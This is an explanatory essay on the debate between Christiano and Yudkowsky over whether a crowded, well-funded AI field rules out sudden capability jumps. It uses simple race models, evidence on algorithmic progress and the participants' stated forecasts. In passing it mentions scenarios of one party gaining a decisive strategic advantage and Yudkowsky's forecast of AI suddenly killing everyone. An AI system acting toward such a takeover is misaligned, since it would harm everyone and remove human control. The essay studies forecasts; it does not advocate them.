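# Do large, well-funded research fields prevent sudden breakthroughs in AI?

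## The claim that a crowded, well-funded field has no surprise jumps

Artificial intelligence (AI) was a small academic subject for most of its history and is now a large industry. Some people who study its future expect AI systems to improve step by step until they can do most human work, while others expect a sudden leap after one group finds an idea that everyone else has missed. How progress happens will affect how much warning the rest of society gets and whether one company or government could pull far ahead of the others.

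A well-known argument for gradual progress in AI comes more from economics than from computer science. When a research area is worth a lot of money, many teams search it, so someone finds each valuable idea early, while it still works badly. The teams then watch one another and improve the idea a little at a time, so it has been visible for years by the time it matters to the world. A crowded, well-funded field should therefore produce few surprise jumps, and AI is becoming such a field.

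The best-known defender of this argument is Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). He holds the continuity view, that AI performance on things people care about will improve without large, unforeseen jumps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the leading advocate of the rival discontinuity view, that a new idea or a crossed threshold could make AI far more capable in a short time.

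### The links in the chain

The argument starts from Christiano's premise that a domain worth a lot of money will generally have many people working on it, which Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed in one of several recorded chats from 2021. The premise also covers profits that have not yet arrived. Christiano allowed that people can fail to notice that a domain is about to become very profitable, but expected more speculative investment when the stakes are higher. In another of the chats, with Ngo and colleagues, Christiano called the link between returns and headcount "a slightly-less-strong fact about sociology". For Christiano, the stronger fact was about technology, that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work. Christiano said that the two beliefs "combine disjunctively", which seems to mean that either alone would largely support the argument.

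When many teams work on a problem, they use up the easy improvements. If a small idea could bring a large gain, somebody would probably have tried it already, so the more people have searched an area, the more work any big improvement is likely to need. Christiano expects leaps in neglected areas. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go far better than earlier programs, and in a debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano attributed this to extremely low investment in playing better Go. Crowdedness, meaning how much money and how many researchers are already at work on a problem, is a matter of degree. Christiano estimated that even language modelling in 2021 was 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the semiconductor industry.

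The argument also depends on the first version of a new technology being weak. Ajeya Cotra, another participant in the 2021 conversations, summarised Christiano's position as the view that new things first happen at small scale in poor prototypes, such as the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, and make a big impact only after a lot of investment and research. A crowded field does not guarantee this, because even a thousand teams can find a weak version early only if one exists, and whether it does depends on the technology. Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out just below a critical point and grows explosively just above it.

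Finally, the improvement has to be visible as well as gradual. If a team improves an idea by small steps in private, outsiders see only the last step. Yudkowsky drew this distinction in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) while discussing Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Codex looked like a big advance on the previous assistant that anyone had deployed, but that comparison leaves out OpenAI's earlier internal prototypes.

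Christiano offered all this as a description of what typically happens, so a single counterexample cannot refute it, but a series of them in crowded fields would. The argument also depends on the decisive work happening in a crowded field. Yudkowsky asked whether it was a "load-bearing assumption" that the research leading to world-changing AI would be mainstream, and Christiano agreed that something like that was.

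### Paradigms, jumps and takeoff

In this debate, a paradigm is a basic approach that many later improvements share. Film was a paradigm in photography, and its improvements ranged from faster emulsions to colour. The digital sensor was another paradigm. In AI, deep learning (training large networks of simple computing units on data) is a paradigm, and so is reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning, in which developers reward a model for working through many steps to a correct answer.

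The state of the art in photography is the best picture that anyone can take at a given date, by any method. Early digital cameras took small, grainy pictures that fell well short of it. But they improved faster than film, and the moment they overtook it is the crossover point. Takeoff in digital photography was the period in which the cameras went from a novelty to something nearly everyone carried. For AI, takeoff means the period in which its effects on the world go from modest to transformative.

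A jump is a step much larger than the earlier trend predicts. If this year's best camera were as sharp as the trend had predicted for twenty years from now, that would be a jump of twenty years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures jumps this way. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump of 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of 100 years or more as a large one. The size of a jump depends on what is being measured. AI Impacts (2015) put Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 at 10 to 25 years based on the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, but was unsure whether it was even a moderate jump based on the cost of ginning.

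The significance of a jump also depends on how fast the field was already moving. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* includes a graph of computer chess ratings with a jump in 2007 worth a bit over five years of progress, which is below the group's threshold for a moderate discontinuity. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can.) But in a field that changes as quickly as AI, five years of progress overnight would be a very big event, so thresholds that suit slower fields such as cotton ginning may be too high for AI.

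### Fast progress can still be smooth

The gradual picture is often called "slow takeoff", which is misleading because it involves much faster growth than any in economic history. Christiano's test for it is whether world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of the dispute, gives the present doubling time as about 25 years. Annual growth would therefore have to rise from around 3% to an average of about 19% over four years before it reached 100%.

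*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on a forecasting model by the researcher Tom Davidson, compares continuous progress to Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is hardly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away. Without requiring a sudden jump, Davidson's model predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. It predicts significantly superhuman AI within another year.

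Smooth progress can also feel sudden to the people living through it. In an account of the dispute, the blogger illustrates this on Yudkowsky's behalf with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a third-tier journal, while going from 66 to 200, at the same rate of progress, changes society completely. This is a real difficulty for the continuity view, which is about performance on things people care about, because steady progress on a technical measure could still bring its practical effects all at once.

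A field that has progressed slowly can still advance abruptly. AI Impacts estimates that a single machine, the cotton gin, delivered a decade or more of progress in a trade where a decade had brought little improvement.

### Step size, lead time and foreseeability

People on both sides tend to treat three separate questions about "surprise jumps" as one: how large the advance is, how long whoever makes it stays ahead, and whether anyone expected it.

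The atomic bomb shows that the size of a technical step, the lead it gives and how foreseeable it is can vary separately. The step was enormous, since the first bombs released thousands of times as much energy as the same weight of ordinary explosive. The American lead lasted about four years, from the test of July 1945 to the Soviet one of August 1949. The bomb was more foreseeable to physicists, who had discussed such a weapon since 1939, than to most of the public, who learned of it from the news about Hiroshima. If a second country had finished its own bomb in the same month, the step would have been just as large, but there would have been no lead. Small steps with long leads are common in business, where a firm with a secret process may hold a slight edge over its rivals for decades.

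The size of a step, the lead time it gives and whether people foresee it raise different worries. AI Impacts says one possible result of a discontinuity is that one party gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else. That arguably requires a large step, but it also requires lead time, because nobody stays dominant for long if rivals copy the step within weeks. Preparation depends more on whether people see powerful AI coming, so a large step that everyone expects is much less dangerous in this respect than a medium-sized one that nobody expects. With warning, people can test weaker systems first and involve governments, but otherwise any safety work has to be ready in advance, without trial and error.

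Of the three conclusions, the crowded-field argument best supports the one about lead time, because when many well-funded teams work on neighbouring problems, a rival is probably close behind. It gives weaker support to the claim that progress comes in small steps. Fifty laboratories can miss the same idea for years and then all have it within months of the first success, so the state of the art can jump even if no team gets far ahead. Whether the argument supports foreseeability depends on the weak early versions being public and on somebody taking them seriously.

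### Where the argument came from

The dispute goes back to late 2008, when Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that very quickly improves its own capabilities. Yudkowsky thought the transition to superintelligence could take anywhere from a few hours to a few years. Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

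*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he rejects. In that scenario, a small team with a tiny share of the world's resources finds a big innovation in the architecture of AI software, applies it to its own system, and races ahead. Hanson objects in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that "innovation is rarely that lumpy". A field's innovation is lumpier the more its total progress depends on a few large ideas rather than many small ones.

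A decade later, Christiano (2018) took up the gradualist side in *Takeoff speeds*. The essay argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first, and that this AGI would already transform the world. Christiano responded to the suggestion that AGI might emerge as a side effect of other work by saying he expected people to see it coming and invest heavily. This gave competition and investment a larger role in the gradualist argument, which Hanson had based more on the general pattern of past innovation. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

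The two sides debated at length in the autumn of 2021. Besides Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, the participants included the AI researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. MIRI published the chat logs, which it describes as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". MIRI is Yudkowsky's institute, but the logs include Christiano's replies in full.

### If enlarging models stops paying

For several years, the simplest argument for smooth progress was that language models got better at a fairly steady rate as developers made them larger and trained them with more computing power. This argument had little to do with how crowded the field was. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano's position in 2021 was that the essential technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and only needed to be scaled up steadily over the coming decades.

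The version of Davidson's model that Open Philanthropy published also assumes that developers reach AGI by improving and scaling up approaches within the current paradigm, "not by discovering new algorithmic paradigms". The model treats better software as a multiplier on hardware, so one computing operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. The length of the takeoff is then roughly the distance in capabilities divided by the average speed of progress across it. The model can produce a very fast takeoff, but it can't be used to predict whether a new paradigm would bring a jump, because it assumes that no new paradigm is needed.

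If the returns from enlarging models shrink, that premise fails, and the case against surprise jumps rests on the crowded-field argument alone. Further progress would then depend on new paradigms, which can arrive in more than one way. A new paradigm may exist for years as a weak method that improves faster than the established one. Christiano said in 2021 that where there were several trend lines he would extrapolate them and estimate the crossover points, which an attentive observer could do with enough early data. Or the new method may hardly work until someone supplies a missing piece, which leaves no trend line to extrapolate. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* raises much the same question about whether the road to AGI will have "aha" moments or be "a long slow grind". The reasoning models of 2024 and 2025, which developers trained to work through long chains of steps before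 answering, are the most recent large test case for the argument.

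## How more money and more teams could smooth progress, with a worked model

Readers of the 2021 chats disagreed in the comments about whether crowding should smooth progress at all. One suggested that the jumpiness of a field depends on two things: how lumpy the available discoveries are, and how much total effort goes into finding them. With the same discoveries available, more people would mean smoother progress, so AI in a world of a trillion people would advance more continuously than it does in ours. Another reader agreed that more people would make progress faster, but asked why they should make it more continuous. (This reader suspected that smooth fields attract many people and not the other way round, which is a separate objection.)

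A small model with made-up numbers helps to answer the question.

### A race to find one idea

Suppose one undiscovered idea would let developers train AI to the same performance with a tenth of the computing power. N teams are looking for it independently. Each finds it at a rate of 0.5% a month, however long it has already been looking, so a lone team would need 200 months on average, or nearly 17 years.

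With N teams the rates add up, so the average wait for the first discovery is 1/(0.005 × N) months. At that point N − 1 teams are still looking, so the average lead time, which is the further wait until a second team finds the idea, is 1/(0.005 × (N − 1)) months.

| Teams | Average wait for the discovery | Average lead over the second finder | Size of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 months | 200 months | tenfold |
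| 20 | 10 months | 10.5 months | tenfold |
| 200 | 1 month | 1 month | tenfold |

Going from 2 teams to 200 cuts the lead from almost 17 years to a month. But the step is still tenfold in every row, because adding teams alone doesn't change what there is to find.

The spread around these averages is wide. With 20 teams, the winner has about a one-in-three chance of staying ahead for more than a year and a one-in-ten chance of staying ahead for more than two.

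The model also assumes that rivals learn nothing from the winner's success. If they could always copy it within six months, perhaps by hiring away staff or studying the product, the average leads would be about 5.9, 4.6 and 1 months. The lead with two teams would then be nearly as short as with 20. A short lead in real life may therefore reflect easy copying more than a crowded field.

Economists have used models of this kind for decades. *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) traces the literature on patent races to Loury (1979) and to Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980). It describes firms that make discoveries at random times, sooner on average if they invest more. In the version in *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018), a firm's chance of winning is its discovery rate divided by the sum of all the firms' rates. These models fix the patent's value in advance, as the model here fixes the gain at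 tenfold, so they can show that competition makes a discovery come sooner but not that it makes the discovery smaller.

Competition might even make results more erratic. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) studied contests in which players choose how much risk to take as well as how hard to try. In risky research, breakthroughs came sooner than a planner acting for all the players would have chosen. In contests with ranked prizes, more unequal prizes raised average performance for a broad class of costs, but also made performance riskier. If most of the money in AI goes to whoever is in front, the same incentive could push teams towards riskier projects.

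### Faster is not the same as smoother

Now suppose that tenfold ideas keep coming, each as hard to find as the last. Twenty teams find one every ten months and 200 teams find one every month. The larger field still progresses in the same tenfold jumps, but ten times as often. The winner's lead, measured in ideas, also stays about the same, because in both fields a team has its discovery to itself for about as long as the field takes to find the next one.

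In this simple case, the sceptical reader was right. The larger field does look smoother in calendar time, because 200 teams make about 12 discoveries a year, give or take three or four, while 20 teams make 1.2 on average and none in about 30% of years. Someone who checks progress every January would find the larger field more regular, but a regulator who needs six months to test each new system would find it much harder to deal with.

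There are also limits to how much extra people can speed up a field. In a discussion of the economics of AI published by Epoch AI, one speaker compared research to engineers improving an assembly line, who can make only so much progress in five minutes however many of them there are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) includes a milder limit, in which each additional research firm lowers the discovery rate of the others. If each team's rate fell with the square root of the number of teams, 200 teams would need about 14 months to find the idea instead of one month, and the lead would also be about 14 months.

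For crowding to make the steps themselves smaller, something further has to be true about the ideas or about how people use them.

### Using an idea while it is still bad

One possibility is that people adopt a new method while it still performs poorly. Suppose the established method improves 1.3-fold a year, and a new one starts at a tenth of its performance but improves threefold a year. The new method catches up after about 2.8 years and needs another 2.8 years to get ten times ahead. The state of the art climbs faster after the crossover, but it never jumps.

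A crowded field helps here because somebody has to fund 2.8 years of work on an inferior product. Christiano made roughly this reply in the comments. He thought that people in small areas ignore a new method until it overtakes the old one, but that people in big areas usually start investing well before then.

Some ideas have no weak early version, and others may pass through that stage too quickly for it to matter. If the new method improved tenfold every month, it would catch up in about a month, and a graph with one point per year would show a jump.

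The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, partly fits the gradual story. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared it with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. They trained small versions of both and measured the compute-equivalent gain, meaning how many times more computing power the LSTM needs to match the Transformer. The gain was 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance and 29-fold at a better level. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching from the LSTM to an early type of Transformer.

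If that is right, developers gained most of the Transformer's advantage gradually, as their budgets grew, although the first gain was already nearly eightfold. But this extrapolates far beyond the experiment, whose largest models had about 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), a tiny fraction of the size of commercial models.

### Ideas that come in parts

A tenfold gain might also consist of ten gains of 1.26 times each, which multiply to about ten. Suppose teams must find the parts in order and each part is ten times as easy to find as the whole, so 20 teams find one part a month on average. The full gain still takes about ten months, but it arrives in small steps. Each discoverer is 26% ahead for about a month, whereas the finder of the undivided idea was ten times ahead for 10.5 months. The timing also becomes more predictable, because the standard deviation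 of the total wait falls from ten months to about three.

A large field probably encourages people to split ideas up. A researcher who finds a 26% improvement can publish it, get credit for it and leave the rest to others, while an isolated team may have no use for only part of an idea. But if none of the ten parts has any effect until the other nine are in place, extra teams can't split up the gain, and all of it arrives with the last part.

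Real improvements lie in between. Gundlach and colleagues also measured smaller changes to language-model training, such as different ways of adjusting the network's weights. Most were worth less than 1.5-fold each. Multiplying the individual gains, including the Transformer's small-scale gain, gives 21.7-fold, but the changes together produced only 7.9-fold. So AI has plenty of small, separable improvements, but they overlap, and ten apparent gains of 1.26-fold may combine to give much less than a tenfold gain.

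Secrecy can hide the small steps from outsiders, but in this model it also makes progress much slower. Twenty teams that share their results get the full gain in about ten months. If all 20 kept their results secret, the fastest would need about eight years. A very large company would lose less time to secrecy because it can divide the search internally.

Firms have reasons to accept some of that disadvantage. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which a firm that finishes the first stage can announce it or hide it. When the firms are unsure how hard the task is, the model predicts that knowledge may pass between them only if one solves the first stage early in the race. Rivals learn from an announcement that the problem is solvable, which helps them even without the details.

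### Many small ideas and a few huge ones

Averaging also makes progress smoother in a large field. If a year's progress is the sum of many independent contributions, the disappointing ones and the lucky ones partly cancel. The variation relative to the total falls as one over the square root of the number of contributions. If the values of individual ideas typically vary by about 100% of the average, a year's total progress varies by about 10% with 100 ideas and about 1% with 10,000.

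Part of this is again just faster progress, because more happens in a year with 10,000 ideas. Progress becomes smoother in the stronger sense if the extra ideas are smaller, or if they belong to separate areas that advance side by side. Suppose AI performance is the average over 100 equally important tasks, measured on a logarithmic scale. A tenfold gain on one task raises that average by about 2.3%. How reassuring this is depends on whether the average is the right measure, and so on where one draws the boundary of the field.

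The cancelling also requires that no single idea be too large. A number called the tail exponent describes how common very large values are. If the exponent is 2, raising a value threshold tenfold makes ideas above it a hundred times as rare. If it is 0.5, they become only about three times as rare, and the distribution has a very heavy tail. The exponent determines how much of a field's total progress typically comes from its single best idea.

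| Tail exponent | Best idea's share of the total, out of 1,000 ideas | Out of 1,000,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | under 1% | under 0.01% |
| 1.5 | about 4.5% | about 0.4% |
| 0.5 | about 60% | about 60% |

With an exponent below 1, the largest idea keeps a sizeable share of the total however many ideas the field produces, because more searching turns up a larger top idea as well as more ordinary ones. With an exponent between 1 and 2, producing more ideas does smooth progress, but more slowly than the square-root rule predicts. So the reader who proposed the two-parameter picture was right that lumpiness and effort both matter, but wrong if the claim was that enough effort always makes progress smooth.

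Gundlach and colleagues provide some evidence of a heavy tail in language models. Efficiency gains multiply, so it is natural to measure each change's share of the total in logarithms. On that basis, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for 72% of the gains they could reconstruct at 2023 levels of computing power. Including a better rule for dividing computing power between larger models and more data brings the share to 88%. They concluded that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest.

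This short list of innovations counts against the assumption that AI progress is the sum of thousands of comparable tweaks. But it is too short to establish a tail exponent, and it omits changes in training data and everything after 2023. It also doesn't show that the state of the art jumped, because a large idea can deliver its benefits slowly, as the Transformer seems to have done.

### A faster trend makes the same step count for less

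A tenfold gain in efficiency equals fewer years of progress in a field that was already improving quickly. It equals 8.8 years of progress if efficiency had been improving 1.3-fold a year, and 2.1 years if it had been improving threefold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates for AI that range from threefold to 60-fold a year, and at 60-fold the same gain would equal less than seven months.

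This makes it very hard for a fast field to produce a discontinuity by the usual definition. AI Impacts counts a jump as a moderate discontinuity if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. That takes a gain of about 14-fold in a field improving 1.3-fold a year, and about 59,000-fold in a field improving threefold a year.

If more money and people speed up the trend, they therefore shrink jumps in this sense. For some purposes that is an improvement. In a fast field, a team that finds a tenfold improvement is only two years ahead of the trend. But the step is still tenfold, and the people who have to respond to it get no more time than they would in a slow field. They may have less, since they were already struggling to keep up.

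The measured rate of progress can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever-larger Transformers that all use the same trick, which roughly doubles efficiency at any size. The series gets about 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but it doesn't improve after the initial doubling compared with an ordinary Transformer. A sudden tenfold gain would be a jump of 4.7 years on the LSTM baseline, while the ordinary Transformer baseline would provide no trend to measure it against. Claims about years of progress in AI therefore need to state the baseline, and a fast trend against an old baseline is weak evidence that the next big step will be unremarkable.

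### When 200 teams search like ten

All the benefits of crowding described so far depend on teams searching independently. Suppose the 200 teams in the model fall into ten groups, and everyone in a group follows the same line of research. The average wait for the idea rises from one month to 20, because there are only ten separate searches. When one group succeeds, its members all get the idea at almost the same time. The field therefore has a long quiet spell followed by a tenfold step that many teams take together, so lead times are short but progress is not at all smooth.

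Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, calculated how much copying can lower the chance of a discovery. In the model, one of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers gets a clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If they each follow their own clue, somebody finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool the clues and all open the most likely box, they find it only 38% of the time, even though that box is more likely to be right than the one named by any single clue. They would do better to ignore the clues and open eight different boxes, which would find the prize half the time.

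Competition for the prize reduces copying but doesn't eliminate it. When eight searchers see the pooled clues, choose their own boxes and split the prize if several of them find it, they have a reason to avoid popular boxes, and the success rate rises to 60%. But they still open fewer than three different boxes on average. A coordinator with the same information could reach 86% by giving each searcher a different box. Copying stops being a problem when clues are very reliable, because everyone can then safely follow the best guess. It is therefore a greater danger in the search for a new paradigm, where the clues are poor, than in improving a method that already works.

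Firms may also crowd into the cheaper projects. *Research Joint Ventures* (2022) models two competing firms choosing among projects that range from cheap to expensive. Both invest in the cheapest projects, neither invests in the most expensive, and only one invests in some of those in between. If the large idea is at the expensive end, a well-funded field may have no team working on it. N should therefore count only the teams that could find that idea, which may be far fewer than all the teams in the field.

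Shared habits weaken averaging too. If the values of any two ideas have a correlation of just 0.1, the yearly variation in the earlier example never falls below about 32%, even with a million ideas.

### Computing power as a shared bottleneck

Teams that think independently may still all have to wait until the same kind of experiment becomes affordable. Suppose that nobody can discover the tenfold idea without an experiment of a certain size, and that once teams can afford one, the idea is fairly easy to find, at a rate of 5% a month per team. For years, 200 teams find nothing. Once the experiment becomes affordable, the first team finds the idea in about three days on average, and the second about three days later. The step is as large as before, and it follows years without results that may have persuaded people there was nothing to find.

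It is unclear whether computing power limits algorithmic discovery in this way. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the best evidence that it often doesn't. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much computing power their inventors had used. The Transformer's inventors used one machine with eight chips. About half of the 36 innovations would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the computing power it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

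These estimates cover only the experiments that the inventors published. They leave out failed attempts and most of the later work of checking that an idea still helps in large models, which may be the expensive part. Among innovations that needed significant computing power, the amount needed also grew about 2.5-fold a year, faster than falling hardware prices can explain.

The results on the Transformer suggest how cheap inventions could depend on expensive hardware. An idea whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in a small experiment, and Gundlach and colleagues point out that some ideas could even make small models worse while making large ones better. A researcher with a small budget would discard such an idea. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that much of what looks like a steady flow of new algorithms may come from steady growth in computing power, which has made a few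 old ideas more valuable every year. In that case, past progress was smooth more because of hardware budgets than because of the number of researchers.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, raise a similar possibility. Each increase in computing power may have made new ideas easy to find, and researchers may have been finding those first. Everyone who could afford the new hardware would then get access to the same easy ideas at around the same time. Eth and Davidson's best guess had been that each doubling of total research effort produces one to four doublings in the efficiency of AI software, but they lowered it to between half a doubling and two doublings for a world where hardware stays fixed.

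They also give reasons to expect a smaller bottleneck. More efficient algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also be used to predict the results of large ones surprisingly well. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Where such forecasts work, a threshold is much less likely to take people by surprise.

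Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for missing computing power. Economists express this as an elasticity of substitution. If it is well above 1, researchers can largely replace computing power, and if it is near 0, extra researchers help little without more computing power. Using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, they estimated an elasticity of 2.58 when they counted the total computing power available for research, and −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run.

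The higher estimate supports the crowded-field argument because it implies that a new team with clever people and few chips adds meaningfully to the search, while the lower one weakens the argument by implying that such a team adds little. Neither estimate is solid, because the data cover only 27 company-years and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a figure reported for OpenAI in 2024.

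More recent work hasn't settled this. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing power for experiments, for training and for running AI research assistants as separate possible bottlenecks, so easing one shortage wouldn't necessarily let every team advance at once. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that some kinds of algorithmic progress would continue even if the total supply of computing power suddenly stopped growing. Some ideas probably need large experiments and others don't, in which case a shared bottleneck would occasionally cause several advances to arrive together but wouldn't halt progress for long.

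A bottleneck in computing power would also favor the teams with the most of it. The model's teams are all alike, but real teams have very different budgets. The computing power used to train notable models has grown about fourfold a year, by an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that pace, a company with four times as much computing power as its nearest rival would reach any threshold about a year earlier, and adding a hundred smaller competitors would not shorten that lead.

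## What Christiano and Yudkowsky each committed to in 2021

In the 2021 chats, Christiano argued mainly from historical experience and offered no model of racing teams. He said that most technologies, and most measures of AI performance, have improved gradually once many people were working on them. He expected the AI that eventually transforms the world to improve gradually too. Events can test such an argument only if the person making it says clearly enough which events would count for or against it. Christiano and Yudkowsky each thought the other hadn't done this.

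### Two premises and a forecast

In November 2021 Christiano reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that a giant jump would surprise him when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, and he doesn't expect such jumps to make up most of the total progress. The second is that valuable problems usually attract many people. He also predicted that any research close to transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did) will be far more crowded than language modelling was in 2021. If so, the last steps to transformative AI probably won't be a jump.

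Because the premises only describe what is typical, Christiano treated a jump as more or less likely depending on how fast the field was already improving, how many people had worked on earlier projects, how many were working on the new one, and how directly each group was aiming at the measure in question. A jump becomes steadily less likely as more people work in the field, but the probability never reaches zero.

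The claim also applies only to the state of the art. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that does nothing useful until somebody tells its builders about one missing trick. Christiano agreed that this happens all the time to individual projects, but he expected it to be rare among the leading ones because they have already picked up the easy tricks.

Christiano sometimes put the same idea in terms of money. He would be surprised if research produced something worth vastly more than it cost, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case someone had picked because it went well. If a company spends $1 billion a year on a technology and suddenly starts earning $1 billion a year from it, that fits his view, but earning $100 billion a year would not. So a sudden product launch isn't in itself a counterexample, even if revenue was zero the month before.

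### How crowded he expected the field to be

Christiano ranked five research areas from least to most crowded. The first was the area that produced EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play. It was followed by language modelling in 2016, computer vision in 2014, language modelling in 2021 and computer vision in 2021. He expected everything near transformative AI to be far more crowded than even computer vision in 2021, and thought EfficientZero's area was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything near transformative AI.

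The list gives an order but no headcounts, though Christiano was more specific about spending. In the September chat with Yudkowsky, he estimated that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected AI spending to reach trillions, largely in the hope of future profits. Later that month, in the conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he estimated that making transformative AI would cost around $10 trillion, including the chip factories and data centres. He thought $100 billion was only slightly high as an estimate for training a single model. These figures were off the cuff, but they commit him to spending growth of at least a hundredfold.

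Christiano thought that AlphaGo was able to leap ahead because a large laboratory had entered an area where individual programmers had set the standard, and that nobody could do the same to an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars. But he also said that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. This qualification matters because progress is smoother when people have already searched for improvements, and money that arrives all at once hasn't yet paid for that search.

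Christiano's forecast also predicts a trend that people can check over time. In his exchange with Ngo and colleagues, he said he expected machine learning to get "less jumpy as the field grows". He was becoming more confident that transformative AI would be "a giant industry rather than an innovation".

### What he accepted

Christiano accepted that his argument depends on the decisive research being mainstream, but by mainstream he meant only that more people would be working on it than were working on language models in 2021. The method wouldn't have to be the most profitable way of doing anything. He thought that even if it needed four times as much data as the best alternative on tasks people cared about, it would excite a lot of investors. This position is easier to defend than the claim that powerful AI will come from whatever is already making the most money, but it assumes investors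 will bet on second-best methods.

Christiano accepted that secret projects can look like jumps from outside, for instance when a company puts 20 person-years into something before announcing it, but he thought this was becoming less common. If he was wrong about that, the public would get much less warning than his view suggests, even if the state of the art still advanced smoothly.

Christiano also allowed that AI methods might change. In the comments, one critic suggested that a qualitatively new idea usually changes the trend without causing a sudden jump, because its first version is only slightly better than what came before. Christiano thought that most new methods start out worse than the old ones, but otherwise found this compatible with his own view. He considered it reasonably likely that AI would look fairly different in 20 years, but fairly unlikely that it would in five. His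 claim that progress is foreseeable therefore applies to the next few years, and someone who accepted it in 2021 could still have had little idea which methods people would be using in 2040.

He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely in one case, where people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly began to. Progress would leap because AI had been improving gradually before researchers put it to use all at once.

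Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about 30%, using a test based on how quickly world output doubles. He gave 10–20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagines. Yudkowsky's main forecast for that world was that economic growth would stay at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano had said he chose the four-year doubling threshold in his test to be faster than any plausible historical precedent. When a reader pointed to two apparent precedents around the agricultural revolution in one set of estimates, Christiano agreed he'd been wrong, though he doubted those estimates.

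These odds are much less one-sided than the tone of the chats. In September Christiano had called Yudkowsky's ideas about thresholds "bonkers". But if someone gives a scenario a 10–20% chance, seeing it happen shouldn't come close to refuting everything he believes, and a government that took those numbers seriously would still have to prepare for a sudden takeoff.

### What he said would count against him

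The clearest test Christiano offered was a big AI application that came from a clever insight in an uncrowded area. The bigger the application and the less crowded the area, the more it would count against his view. He said he would be "actually for real surprised" if the EfficientZero paper turned out to contain a crucial ingredient for making robots work. A single example from a field within a few orders of magnitude of the crowdedness he expected around transformative AI would seriously challenge his view, and one anywhere close to transformative AI would falsify it.

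In the September conversation with Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky asked what would make him think that he was living in Yudkowsky's world. He named several signs:

- AI looks technically able to do far more than it does in practice, or looks very smart and adds little value.
- The AI industry as a whole grows slowly.
- A change of algorithm helps as much as making the model ten times larger, on a task that looks as if it should be worth a lot of money.
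- AI passes a competently run Turing test (a judge tries to tell it from a person and fails) while remaining economically unimportant.
- A company like Google runs huge projects to automate its own work, with little effect on the outside economy.

The item about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because a few minutes later Christiano said he might expect one innovation worth a tenfold increase in model size in any given important task, as long as such innovations made up a minority of the progress. One would therefore be normal, but several would be evidence against his view. He said of other items on the list, too, that what matters is how often they happen.

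He also named developments that he didn't expect before the start of a four-year period in which world output doubles, such as AI that could carry out the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help, or prototypes of factories that could build new factories in under two years. These predictions are useful because nobody has to judge how crowded a field is to check them. But they test his view that AI's economic effects will keep pace with its abilities, and factors unrelated to jumps, such as regulation, could delay those effects.

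### Nearly all of the technology and almost none of the impact

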